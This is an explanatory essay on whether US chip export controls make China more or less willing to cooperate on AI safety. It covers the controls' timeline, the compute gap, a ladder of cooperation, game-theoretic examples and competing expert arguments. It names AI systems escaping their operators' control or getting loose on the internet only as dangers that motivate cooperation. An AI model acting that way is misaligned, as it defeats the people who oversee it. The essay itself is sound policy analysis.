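# Whether technology denial makes China more or less willing to cooperate on AI safety

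## What the United States denies China, and what would count as cooperation

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips and the machines that make them, and for most of that time officials have refused applications by default. This policy is in tension with the American interest in working with China to reduce the dangers of AI, such as AI-run attacks on computer networks or systems that escape their operators' control. Most plans for reducing these dangers need both governments to take part, because the two countries are far ahead of everyone else in AI.

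Researchers disagree about how denying China technology affects its willingness to cooperate on AI safety. Some argue that if China is kept behind in AI, it will want limits on the leading country and will bargain for them. Others argue that denial creates distrust, removes China's reason to help govern frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), and pushes China to race and to build its own institutions.

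### Why chips, and what the controls cover

The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers a little at a time as the model predicts pieces of text, which takes an enormous amount of multiplication. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips the American company Nvidia is known for, do thousands of these multiplications at once. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of GPUs used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites expert estimates that the number could reach millions by 2030. Labs need more chips to run finished models for customers and to test ideas for the next one. This computing power is usually called compute. The American lab Anthropic spent over ten times more on it in 2025 than the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter from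 Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress.

Chips are also easier to deny than ideas. An algorithm can be emailed abroad, but only a few firms can make advanced chips, and they depend on equipment and memory from a few others in Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, concludes that Washington cannot slow China much without those allies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further and calls the idea of a chip chokepoint outdated, because labs such as China's DeepSeek now owe much of their progress to more efficient methods. But it acknowledges that the controls limit the compute Chinese companies have. That is enough for both arguments about cooperation, which require only that China has less compute than it wants.

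The controls cover the chips themselves above a performance threshold, the tools and specialised memory China would need to make its own and, since November 2026, remote access, meaning the renting of computing power from chips in another country. They reach some foreign goods made with American technology, which is how an office in Washington can stop a factory in Taiwan from filling a Chinese order. That office is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its main decisions since 2022, with those of the White House, are these:

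- 7 October 2022: BIS releases the first broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- 17 November 2023: an update from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) takes effect, closing gaps and covering firms with headquarters in China wherever they operate.
- December 2024: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tighten the controls on chipmaking tools and memory.
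- January 2025: the outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for chip exports to the whole world.
- April 2025: the Commerce Department bans sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit the earlier rules, and in July it reverses the ban.
- 13 May 2025: BIS announces that it is dropping the Diffusion Rule, though Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, note that it left the text on the books and simply did not enforce it.
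- November 2025: the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspends for a year, to 9 November 2026 unless extended, a rule extending controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies.
- January 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moves Nvidia's stronger H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
- 31 May 2026: BIS guidance confirms that the 2023 requirement still applies to Chinese-owned firms abroad.
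- 19 November 2026: the remote-access rule takes effect and, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule.

Denial has therefore increased, partly eased and increased again, and this variation makes its effects easier to study. The United States also no longer decides alone whether China gets the technology. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that no Chinese company had received any H200 chips by mid-May 2026 because Beijing would not let its companies buy them.

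### How far ahead the United States is

The United States has far more AI compute than China. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz estimate (27 October 2026) that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That ratio of roughly seven to one is not shrinking. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the chips by number but about 10% of the compute, so its average chip is a good deal weaker.

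Chinese factories will probably not close the gap soon. Epoch AI's Venkat Somala estimated in September 2026 that Huawei, the main Chinese rival to Nvidia, would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. He attributes the shortfall first to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and estimates that Huawei will produce around 1% as much as Nvidia through 2028 if it can use only Chinese-made memory. McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, had estimated 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, using assumptions meant to favour Huawei. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, reports that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

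Chinese companies can use more computing power than the legal chip trade would suggest. Juniewicz estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Her middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Estimates of each country's share of compute also count chips by location, so a cluster that ByteDance rents in Malaysia presumably counts as Malaysian.

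In models the lead is a matter of months, and exactly how many depends on who is measuring:

| Date of estimate or data | Who measured | Chinese models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | seven months on average (range four to 14) |
| May 2026 | US government evaluators | about eight months |
| 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025 |

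The first row comes from Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines many tests. The British figure, which NDTV reported, covers only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It fits with what Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson found in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*: the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The American figure is the least favourable to China. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* pointed out that a less charitable reader could dismiss it because American models did best on tests that only the US government can run.

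The gap looks even smaller on public tests. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-owned China Daily, put it at about 3%. The same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, fourth in the world and three points behind the best American model, according to the South Korean report *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

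Averages like these can hide a large gap in a dangerous skill. British and American government testers examined an earlier Moonshot model for NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2% overall on hacking tests, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Yet by October, 박 reports, a DeepSeek model ranked second in the world on Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity tests. Either DeepSeek was always stronger here, Chinese labs caught up fast, or the two sets of tests measure different things.

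Published estimates of how many months China is behind also mostly do not separate what it can do with its own chips, talent and data from what it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) makes this distinction. If China stays within six months of the United States by copying, it would fall further behind if the copying stopped, and it would have less to gain from slowing the United States down.

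### A ladder of cooperation

AI safety cooperation means joint or reciprocal steps to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. The steps differ so much in what they ask of a government that "is China cooperating?" has no single answer. They can be put in a rough order:

1. Talks. Officials meet and describe their worries and their policies.
2. Shared declarations. Both governments put their names to a principle, and nobody checks whether they keep to it.
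3. Incident alerts. Each promises to warn the other quickly when, say, an AI system gets loose on the internet.
4. Domestic safety rules that also protect others. A government makes its own companies test a model for help with biological weapons, for instance, and foreigners are safer too.
5. Exchange of testing methods. Government scientists show each other how they look for dangerous abilities.
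6. Verified limits on development. Both sides cap something, such as the compute in a training run, and let the other check.

A costly commitment is a promise that requires a state to give up something it wants, rather than one it would keep anyway. Verified limits are a clear case, because a government that accepts them forgoes capability and lets a rival look inside its data centres. Talks and declarations require almost no sacrifice. Incident alerts are easy to agree to, but honouring the agreement can mean admitting an embarrassing failure to a rival. Exchanging testing methods requires a moderate sacrifice, because a good test for a dangerous ability reveals something about how to produce it.

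It is hard to tell whether domestic AI safety rules show willingness to cooperate. They can cost companies a great deal, but a government that fears AI accidents would pass them even if it had no interest in cooperating with other countries. The rules count as evidence only where they go beyond what the government wanted for itself, or where it offers them in exchange for something.

### The missing comparison

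The question is whether China is more or less willing to move up this ladder of cooperation than it would have been without denial. Cooperation could have grown since 2022 even though denial held it back, or shrunk for reasons unrelated to chips. The right comparison is with how willing China would be if it could buy the technology it wanted and everything else were the same, which nobody can observe.

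Outsiders cannot directly observe a government's willingness to cooperate. A government that badly wants limits has reason to hide it, since the other side would demand more if it knew, and a government with no interest in limits may still attend talks for the sake of its reputation or in the hope of getting chips. The main reason to care about commitments that require a government to give something up is that they are hard to fake.

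Denial and distrust also rise together. Washington tightens controls when it is most afraid of China, which tends to be when Beijing trusts Washington least, so talks that fail just after a new rule might have failed without it. Two leaders who want a good summit may likewise relax a control and restart a dialogue in the same month. The summit explains both changes, but the relaxed control will look like the cause of the dialogue.

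Other things were changing too. The United States changed presidents in January 2025, and the two countries have fought over tariffs. AI itself changed most. The first controls came out weeks before ChatGPT, and a Chinese official who is more willing to discuss AI accidents in 2026 than in 2022 may only be responding to what the systems can now do.

The case for bargaining requires China to actually be behind, while the case from distrust requires only that China's leaders see the United States trying to keep it behind. Controls so leaky that a third of a country's compute is smuggled in could therefore cause as much resentment as effective ones but provide little leverage (the ability to obtain a concession by offering to lift a burden or threatening to impose one).

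### What each argument predicts

Nobody can run the experiment, but the two arguments do lead one to expect different things, and past cases can be checked against them.

| What happens | If being behind makes China more willing | If denial makes China less willing |
|---|---|---|
| Controls tighten | China proposes limits, or offers safety commitments in return for relief | China delays or breaks off talks and cites the controls |
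| Controls loosen | China takes the chips and loses interest in limits | China returns to talks and accepts higher rungs |
| China catches up | Its interest in limits fades | Its stake in a shared arrangement grows, and it accepts more |
| China states its terms | It asks for caps on the leader and offers caps on itself | It wants the controls gone before any serious discussion of safety |
| China invests effort | It works on arrangements that would bind the United States | It builds its own chips and its own institutions |

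The best test in the table is probably what happens as China catches up, because the predictions are opposite and a state's relative position changes slowly enough to watch. The last row is the weakest test, because a rising power would want its own chip industry and its own international bodies whatever Washington did. A suspended dialogue is better evidence than either side's speeches, but dialogue is only the lowest level of cooperation, and a government loses very little by giving up talks in protest.

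Denial may also matter less than both camps suppose. If so, China's moves on AI safety should follow summits, changes of leader and frightening AI incidents, with no particular relation to when the United States introduced its controls. The two arguments can also both be right, but about different levels of cooperation. Being behind might make China want verified limits more, while the controls might destroy the trust it would need to let American inspectors in.

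## The argument that a China kept behind would want limits on the leader

The argument for denial as a route to cooperation is that China will resist a limit on AI development while it hopes to catch up, because the limit would make it give up a race it thinks it can win. If China lost that hope, a limit on both countries might be the best outcome it could get. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a short version of this argument during the Beijing summit of May 2026. As Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead. But he was speaking for the US government, and a government can be happy to discuss guardrails that it would never accept.

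Chris McGuire has made the argument in full. He led US-China AI policy on the National Security Council under President Biden and before that worked on arms control with Russia at the State Department.

### McGuire's three options

McGuire (2026), in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written just before the Beijing summit, starts from a low opinion of China's willingness to cooperate. He thinks its leaders worry much more about falling further behind than about terrorists using an AI model to build a weapon. In his view they want safety talks mainly as a way to get technology, and he cites the 2024 talks in Geneva, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls. His argument then runs as follows:

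1. China is about eight months behind and believes it can close the gap.
2. A serious limit would get in the way of closing it, so China will refuse one, or sign and not comply.
3. Tighter controls could widen the American lead to 18 or 24 months. Chinese firms still depend on American technology, which they buy, rent through the cloud, smuggle in or use to make their own chips.
4. If China saw a wide and growing gap, and saw American AI as a grave threat to its security, it would probably welcome talks that restrained the United States even modestly.
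5. China would then keep its side of the agreement, for fear that the United States would use its better AI to catch any cheating and retaliate.

McGuire sees three ways to change China's attitude. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up and hope for goodwill. It could apply "maximum pressure" by closing every loophole in the controls. Or it could leave things as they are and wait for an AI version of the Cuban Missile Crisis, the 1962 confrontation that brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war.

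He rejects loosening because the United States would have to trust China to honour the agreement and not to turn its new AI against American interests. He rejects waiting because it depends entirely on a disaster bad enough to change minds in Beijing. He grants that fear worked in the nuclear case. The two superpowers' negotiations had produced nothing of substance before the Cuban missile crisis, but within a year of it they had signed a hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

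That leaves maximum pressure, which McGuire would combine with talks. The talks would cover only safety, with export controls off the agenda, and he does not expect them to produce an agreement soon. His theory is hard to test because both he and the people who blame export controls for China's refusal would predict that China refuses limits today. A proper test would require China to be 18 months behind, and Epoch AI's index shows no gap that wide at any time since 2023.

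The article gives no calculation for the 18 or 24 months, but McGuire defended the idea that the controls could produce such a lead when he debated the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, on the podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* (2026). He said the controls hurt more as each generation of models needs more chips. Huawei's best chip, he said, was about five times worse than Nvidia's, and on Huawei's own plans it would be 17 times worse in two years. He thought that by 2027 or 2028 China might not have enough compute at home to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. He conceded that distillation helps Chinese labs more as American models improve, because it gives them more to copy.

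The measurements so far do not support his argument. After four years of controls the gap is still only months, and British testers found it shrinking in 2026. But the controls have had large loopholes throughout. In the debate, McGuire pointed out that DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on American cloud services. BIS did not act against remote access until November 2026, so the effect of that action on the gap has yet to appear.

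### Chips as the reward for joining

In McGuire's version, China gets American restraint but no chips. Other supporters of the controls would trade the controls themselves for an agreement. They point out that states give up weapons as part of an arms treaty, not beforehand as a gesture. If Washington gave China equal access to chips first, China would be well placed to race and would have less reason to sign anything. Washington would also have given up something it could have offered in return.

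Mallaby would make a similar trade for a different reason. He supported the controls in 2023 and now thinks they have failed. He told The Wire China in 2026 that he would not drop them unilaterally, but that loosening them as a "sweetener" would be worth considering if it secured an agreement. The agreement he wants would have both governments review models before release and keep the most powerful ones from being open-weight. He thinks the controls have given the United States a lead of only six months, so it would lose little by trading them away. But if the controls do so little, China has little reason to make concessions to have them removed.

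Two proposals from 2024 would turn the trade into a standing arrangement with many members. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to spread the benefits of nuclear technology while guarding against its dangers. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and work together to keep dangerous systems away from non-members, partly through controls on chips and cloud computing. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier hardware and software.

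*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the mechanism in more detail. A new international agency would check how each country regulates frontier AI, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips in large numbers. A country that failed could fix the problems and reapply. Belfield expects the threat of exclusion to last because chips go out of date in months or a few years, which makes stockpiling them pointless. A country that cheated would keep its old chips but fall behind the frontier.

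He would build the system in four phases. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner in a registry. Random audits would follow. Next, chipmakers would add hardware that can confirm a chip's location, or that slows or stops the chip unless its digital permission is regularly renewed. Members would not use the system to withhold chips from countries outside the safety agreement until the last phase.

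Belfield acknowledges that China might see all this as one more hostile act. He answers that the existing controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while his agreement would at least give it a way to regain access. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies, but he warns that excluding China would make the arrangement much weaker if the country succeeds in building its own chip industry. The offer of chips is therefore worth most now and loses value with every advance Huawei makes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes preparatory steps to protect this advantage, such as keeping advanced chip production within a small group of countries.

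### A worked example

Some invented numbers can illustrate how the bargain works. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to either country and losing it is worth −40. Racing also lowers each country's payoff by 20, whoever wins, because both hurry and neglect safety, which leads to expected harm from accidents. A mutual limit is worth 30 to each. China's chance of winning is *p*, and the American chance is 1 − *p*.

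For China, racing is worth 100*p* − 40(1 − *p*) − 20, or 140*p* − 60. China prefers the limit when this is less than 30, which happens when *p* is below 90/140, or about 0.64.

Racing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 40*p* − 20, or 80 − 140*p*, to the United States. The United States prefers the limit when that value is less than 30, which is when *p* is above 50/140, or about 0.36.

| China's chance of winning | Racing is worth, to China | Racing is worth, to the United States | Who prefers the limit (worth 30) |
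|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 38 | −18 | Only the United States |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 | Both |
| 0.3 | −18 | 38 | Only China |
| 0.2 | −32 | 52 | Only China |

Controls that cut China's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5 make it willing to accept the limit, as McGuire expects. If they go on to cut that chance to 0.2, China wants the limit even more, but the United States refuses because it now expects 52 from racing and only 30 from the limit.

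Each government acts on its own estimate of *p*, which may be wrong. If China puts its chance at 0.7 and the United States puts China's chance at 0.3, neither will sign, even if the true figure is 0.5. Controls could help by making China less optimistic, but only if its leaders believe the controls work. Smuggled chips and good results on public tests encourage them to believe otherwise.

The harm an accident would do matters at least as much as the odds. If the harm is zero, no value of *p* makes both countries prefer the limit. If it is 50, both prefer the limit whenever *p* is between about 0.14 and 0.86. Greater fear of accidents thus makes both governments more willing to accept a limit, while pressure on China makes one more willing and the other less. McGuire treats a catastrophe as the only thing that could create such fear, but smaller incidents, or tests that both governments trust,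 might also create it. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) suggests starting with talks on how to test models for extreme risks, and notes that a Shanghai lab's own tests have already given results similar to Anthropic's.

The example also assumes that a limit is worth the same to both countries, which need not be true. Whatever the value of *p*, racing is worth 20 to the two countries combined and the limit is worth 60, so some division of the 60 always leaves both better off than racing. At *p* = 0.2, both would be better off with a limit worth 65 to the United States and −5 to China. Such a limit might bind China tightly while leaving the American lead mostly in place.

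McGuire seems to have an agreement like this in mind, since he says that China would have little leverage and that the constraints on the United States could be modest. China's leaders would have to accept second place in writing. They would find this very hard to do because, by McGuire's account, Chinese military strategists already see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.

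### Whether the leader would still want limits

American policy in 2026 looks much like the lower rows of the table. President Trump told reporters in September that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI wins," according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He then told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. When President Xi Jinping visited the White House that month, it was Xi who showed some openness to boundaries, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed on a channel for incident alerts. But Trump was reluctant to go further because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on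 AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

So China, which was behind, sounded more open to limits than the United States did. This is weak evidence, because Xi's remarks committed China to nothing, and Trump has long opposed guardrails and might still oppose them if the United States were behind. Not all Americans near the frontier share his view. Roytburg also reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council that week for shared international rules. Their companies lead the race, but they want limits anyway, apparently because they think an accident would do great harm.

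McGuire's own position is a bigger problem for the argument. In the debate with Mallaby, he said that keeping as large a lead over China as possible should be the enduring aim of American policy. A government with that aim will never decide that its lead is large enough to trade some of it away. He also said that Biden's officials had considered managing AI jointly with China and judged it far riskier than a clear American advantage. If they were right, the United States should prefer racing to accepting the limit at most values of *p*, and pressure on China cannot change that.

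He replies that rivals can cooperate on safety while still competing. The United States developed permissive action links, locks that stop anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon, and quietly worked with the Russians on them while the two countries remained adversaries. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from thieves and rogue officers. The example supports exchanges of testing methods, which don't require either side to slow down. It gives little reason to expect verified limits on development, because locking warheads does not reduce their number.

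### Whether China would believe the offer

An offer to lift the controls is useful only if China expects the United States to honor it. McGuire recalls that Biden's team wanted a lead in AI for its military, intelligence and economic value. Those reasons for the controls would all remain after a safety agreement.

Many people in Washington also oppose the trade on principle. Singer, who wants talks, says the United States should reject any deal that swaps chips for safety commitments. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants the government to strengthen the controls and resist pressure to bargain with access to technology. Chatham House notes that while Trump was relaxing the rules, members of Congress were pushing a Chip Security Act to tighten them. Given this opposition, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably doubt that a president's promise would last.

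US chip policy since 2025 has made this problem worse. When the government reversed its ban on selling the H20 to China, it asked for 15% of the revenue in return. Just Security argues that such reversals give customers good reason to turn to Chinese suppliers, whose supply does not depend on Washington's next deal. In December 2025 Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200 for a 25% share, according to FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). A Chinese official who watched this might conclude that Washington can ease controls without any safety concession and reimpose them without any Chinese violation.

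Such doubts make an agreement harder to reach, but a China far enough behind would still sign. Suppose, in the illustrative example, that 20 of the 30 points China gets from the limit come from access to chips, and that China thinks it has only an even chance of keeping that access. The limit is then worth 20 points to China, and it signs only if *p* is below 80/140, or about 0.57, instead of 0.64.

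The chips Belfield describes, which need renewed permission to keep working, could make the offer easier for Washington to deliver, because Washington could switch them off if China cheated. But Washington could also threaten to switch them off in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs. Belfield mentions a possible remedy, hardware that several parties must approve before a large training run can start. If China were one of those parties, it too could veto a run.

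McGuire avoids the problem of chips by not offering any, but his proposal has a similar problem. Fear of American retaliation is supposed to make China comply, and his article describes nothing comparable to make the United States comply. A China two years behind would have trouble detecting a secret American training run and more trouble punishing one. A wider lead therefore makes an American promise of restraint worth less to China, unless inspectors whom both sides trust can check it.

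### Bargaining or a crash programme

A government that fears a rival's weapons may negotiate, or it may build its own as fast as it can. In the example, suppose that China's chance is 0.3 and that a crash programme would raise it to 0.5 but subtract 15 points from China's payoff. Racing is then worth −18 to China without the programme and 10 − 15, or −5, with it. The limit, worth 30, is better for China than either, but at these odds the United States prefers to race and will not offer it. China therefore starts the crash programme. If the programme succeeds, racing is worth only 10 to the United States, which starts to want the limit. An agreement follows because China caught up, which is the opposite of what McGuire predicts.

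Supporters of the controls reply that China was going to build its own chips anyway. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* notes that China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago, and argues that they intend to keep buying American chips while building up their own industry. This is a good answer to the claim that sales would keep China dependent, but it does not show that the controls had no effect on the size or urgency of China's effort. A better reply is that a crash programme may fail. If Huawei makes less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, extra money may not raise the programme's chances of success much before the late 2020s, and bargaining could look better to China in the meantime.

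Asia Society describes how China gained leverage of its own in the dispute over export controls by restricting rare earths and other critical minerals. If China can get chip controls eased by withholding minerals that American industry needs, it has no reason to offer safety commitments in return.

*Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a reply to Zilan Qian, a critic of the controls, makes the more modest claim that the United States can contain China and work with it at the same time, partly because different people do the two jobs. Think tanks such as RAND work on the controls, while groups such as METR, which evaluates frontier models, talk to Chinese researchers about safety. The essay concedes that the controls hinder cooperation slightly, and that trying to stop China from developing today's frontier models hinders it unnecessarily. It proposes banning chip sales but letting Chinese companies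 rent computing power widely, with monitoring for dangerous uses.

McGuire acknowledged in the debate that rented computing power has an advantage as leverage, though he now considers it a loophole. A cloud provider can cut off a customer at once, whereas a ban on chip exports takes years to have its full effect because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. The remote-access rule of November 2026 does the opposite of what the essay recommends.

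## The argument that denial makes China less willing

In May 2026, when the two governments were considering AI talks, Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* found experts split. Some thought that talks would require keeping or tightening the controls, and others that they would require loosening them. People who favour loosening often say simply that denial destroys trust. They may mean any of five things:

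1. **Resentment.** China takes the controls as an attack and no longer wants to deal with the attacker.
2. **Suspicion.** Beijing decides that "safety" is one more way of holding China back.
3. **Lost stake.** A country shut out of frontier AI gains little from helping to govern it.
4. **Racing.** China hurries to catch up and takes less care over safety.
5. **Rival institutions.** China builds its own bodies and puts its effort there.

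### Resentment and lost trust

Sebastian Mallaby, who would trade the controls for an agreement, told The Wire China that the Chinese could hardly avoid seeing the controls as "an act of aggression". The controls even cover advice from people with American connections on running chip clusters. Mallaby thinks this hurts dialogue but does not rule it out.

Xiao (2026), deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes a more practical version of the argument in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. Xiao notes that Chinese and Western experts already discuss many of the technical problems in unofficial meetings. Official talks lack political confidence, so Xiao asks both governments not to announce new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. If Xiao is right, a rule issued the week before a meeting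 should do more damage than the same rule issued a year earlier.

Game theory offers one reason why lost trust could block an agreement that both countries want. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) compares AI to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 4, a rabbit is worth 3, and hunting the stag alone is worth nothing. Hunting the stag together is stable, because a hunter who switched to rabbits would get 3 instead of 4. Hunting rabbits separately is also stable, because a hunter who switched to the stag would get nothing. A hunter who thinks the other will cooperate with probability *q* expects 4*q* from the stag, and should join only if *q* is above 0.75.

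For Babic and Wong, who teach at the University of Hong Kong, the stag represents both avoiding dangerous mistakes, such as reckless use of AI in a conflict, and gaining commercially from working together. Cooperation can collapse even if these benefits stay the same. If a new chip rule lowers China's estimate of *q* from 0.8 to 0.7, China goes after the rabbit, although it would still prefer the stag.

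The argument fails if racing while the other side holds back has a higher payoff than cooperating. If that payoff is 5, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country should race whatever it expects the other to do. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to people who want to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across the board. The paper rejects the view, arguing that they overestimate the rewards of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. Babic and Wong reject it because one country's use of a model does not use the model up. Their point holds for software but not for military superiority, which only one of the two countries can have.

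Experiments suggest that American restrictions harden Chinese opinion. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China that found US protectionism reduced support for trade. Parallel experiments found that it also reduced support for technology cooperation. Part of the reason was a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular. Agarwal, in *US protectionism hits China hardest, and Chinese are more averse to trade*, reports the study's warning that Beijing could face a destabilising backlash if it made trade concessions despite strong public opposition.

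Another randomised experiment, *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, reminded Chinese internet users either of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies or of AI competition between the two countries. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with private companies, probably out of nationalism. Denial may therefore increase public support for the firms it is meant to weaken.

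Ordinary opinion surveys find hostility too. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* reports that 83% of respondents to a poll conducted from April to June 2025 did not see the United States as a friend. China Focus' *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* reports that the 2,506 people it surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026 supported retaliation against new export sanctions even if it harmed China's economy. In response to the chip controls, they preferred restricting rare earth exports over investing in China's own chip industry, which China Focus interprets as a sign of frustration.

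But hostility has not made the public reject cooperation. The Chicago Council's respondents wanted a mix of cooperation and containment. The *2025 Chinese Outlook on International Security*, a survey by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, found that people supported economic cooperation with the United States even though they believed it was trying to contain China. These results concern trade and the relationship in general, and people who support trade may be indifferent to inspections of data centres.

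It is also unclear how much of the hostility comes from the controls. According to China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), Chinese feeling towards the United States fell from 37 to 34 out of 100 in the second half of 2025. Washington eased several of its controls in those months, so tariffs and Taiwan may have mattered more. In *Understanding Hawkishness in Chinese Public Opinion*, Gueorguiev defines hawkishness as pessimism about cooperation, and his surveys suggest that it reflects conditions inside China more than pressure from abroad.

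The diplomatic record of 2026 also suggests that resentment does not prevent talks. Yicai Global's November opinion piece *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026) says that the two countries made more progress on AI cooperation that year than people had expected. Resentment could still prevent verified limits, which would require much more trust.

### Safety as another name for containment

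A suspicious government thinks the real purpose of a safety proposal is to hold China back, whereas a resentful one might still think the proposal sincere. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) paraphrases a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke traces the worry to Washington's habit of citing national security to justify blacklists and export controls. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control and also opposed "overstretching the national security concept".

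Chinese state media have complained about technology denial for years. After US-China AI talks in Geneva in 2024, an expert quoted in Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* said the United States tended to weaponise AI to keep its advantage and suppress China's development.

Americans have given Beijing grounds for suspicion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in frontier AI, which he said would require China's cooperation. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the essay also urged Washington to keep restricting chips and chipmaking equipment to preserve the American lead. A Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called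 the essay a "Cold War playbook". McGuire's plan gives Beijing stronger grounds for suspicion, because he wants to widen the American lead first and negotiate limits afterwards.

If suspicion holds China back, Beijing should accept a safety measure that it helped to write and refuse the same measure from Washington. It should also object most to measures that would freeze the gap. Its behaviour in September 2026 fits both predictions. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) reports that Beijing rejected the slowdown while publishing its own updated AI risk framework, and quotes an analyst who said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, sums up Beijing's demand as an equal seat in setting AI standards. Later that month China did agree to a channel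 for incident alerts, which does not require anyone to slow AI development.

But the United States refused the slowdown as well. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, recalls that before the September summit Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same. Nobody is denying the United States chips, so a government can refuse to slow down for reasons other than denial.

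Lifting the controls might not end suspicion of American motives either, because any limit that applies equally to both countries while China is behind keeps China behind, whatever its author intended. That suspicion has not stopped Chinese scientists from working on safety. Thorbecke cites figures from Concordia AI, a research group that tracks AI safety in China, showing that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026.

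### A stake in the frontier

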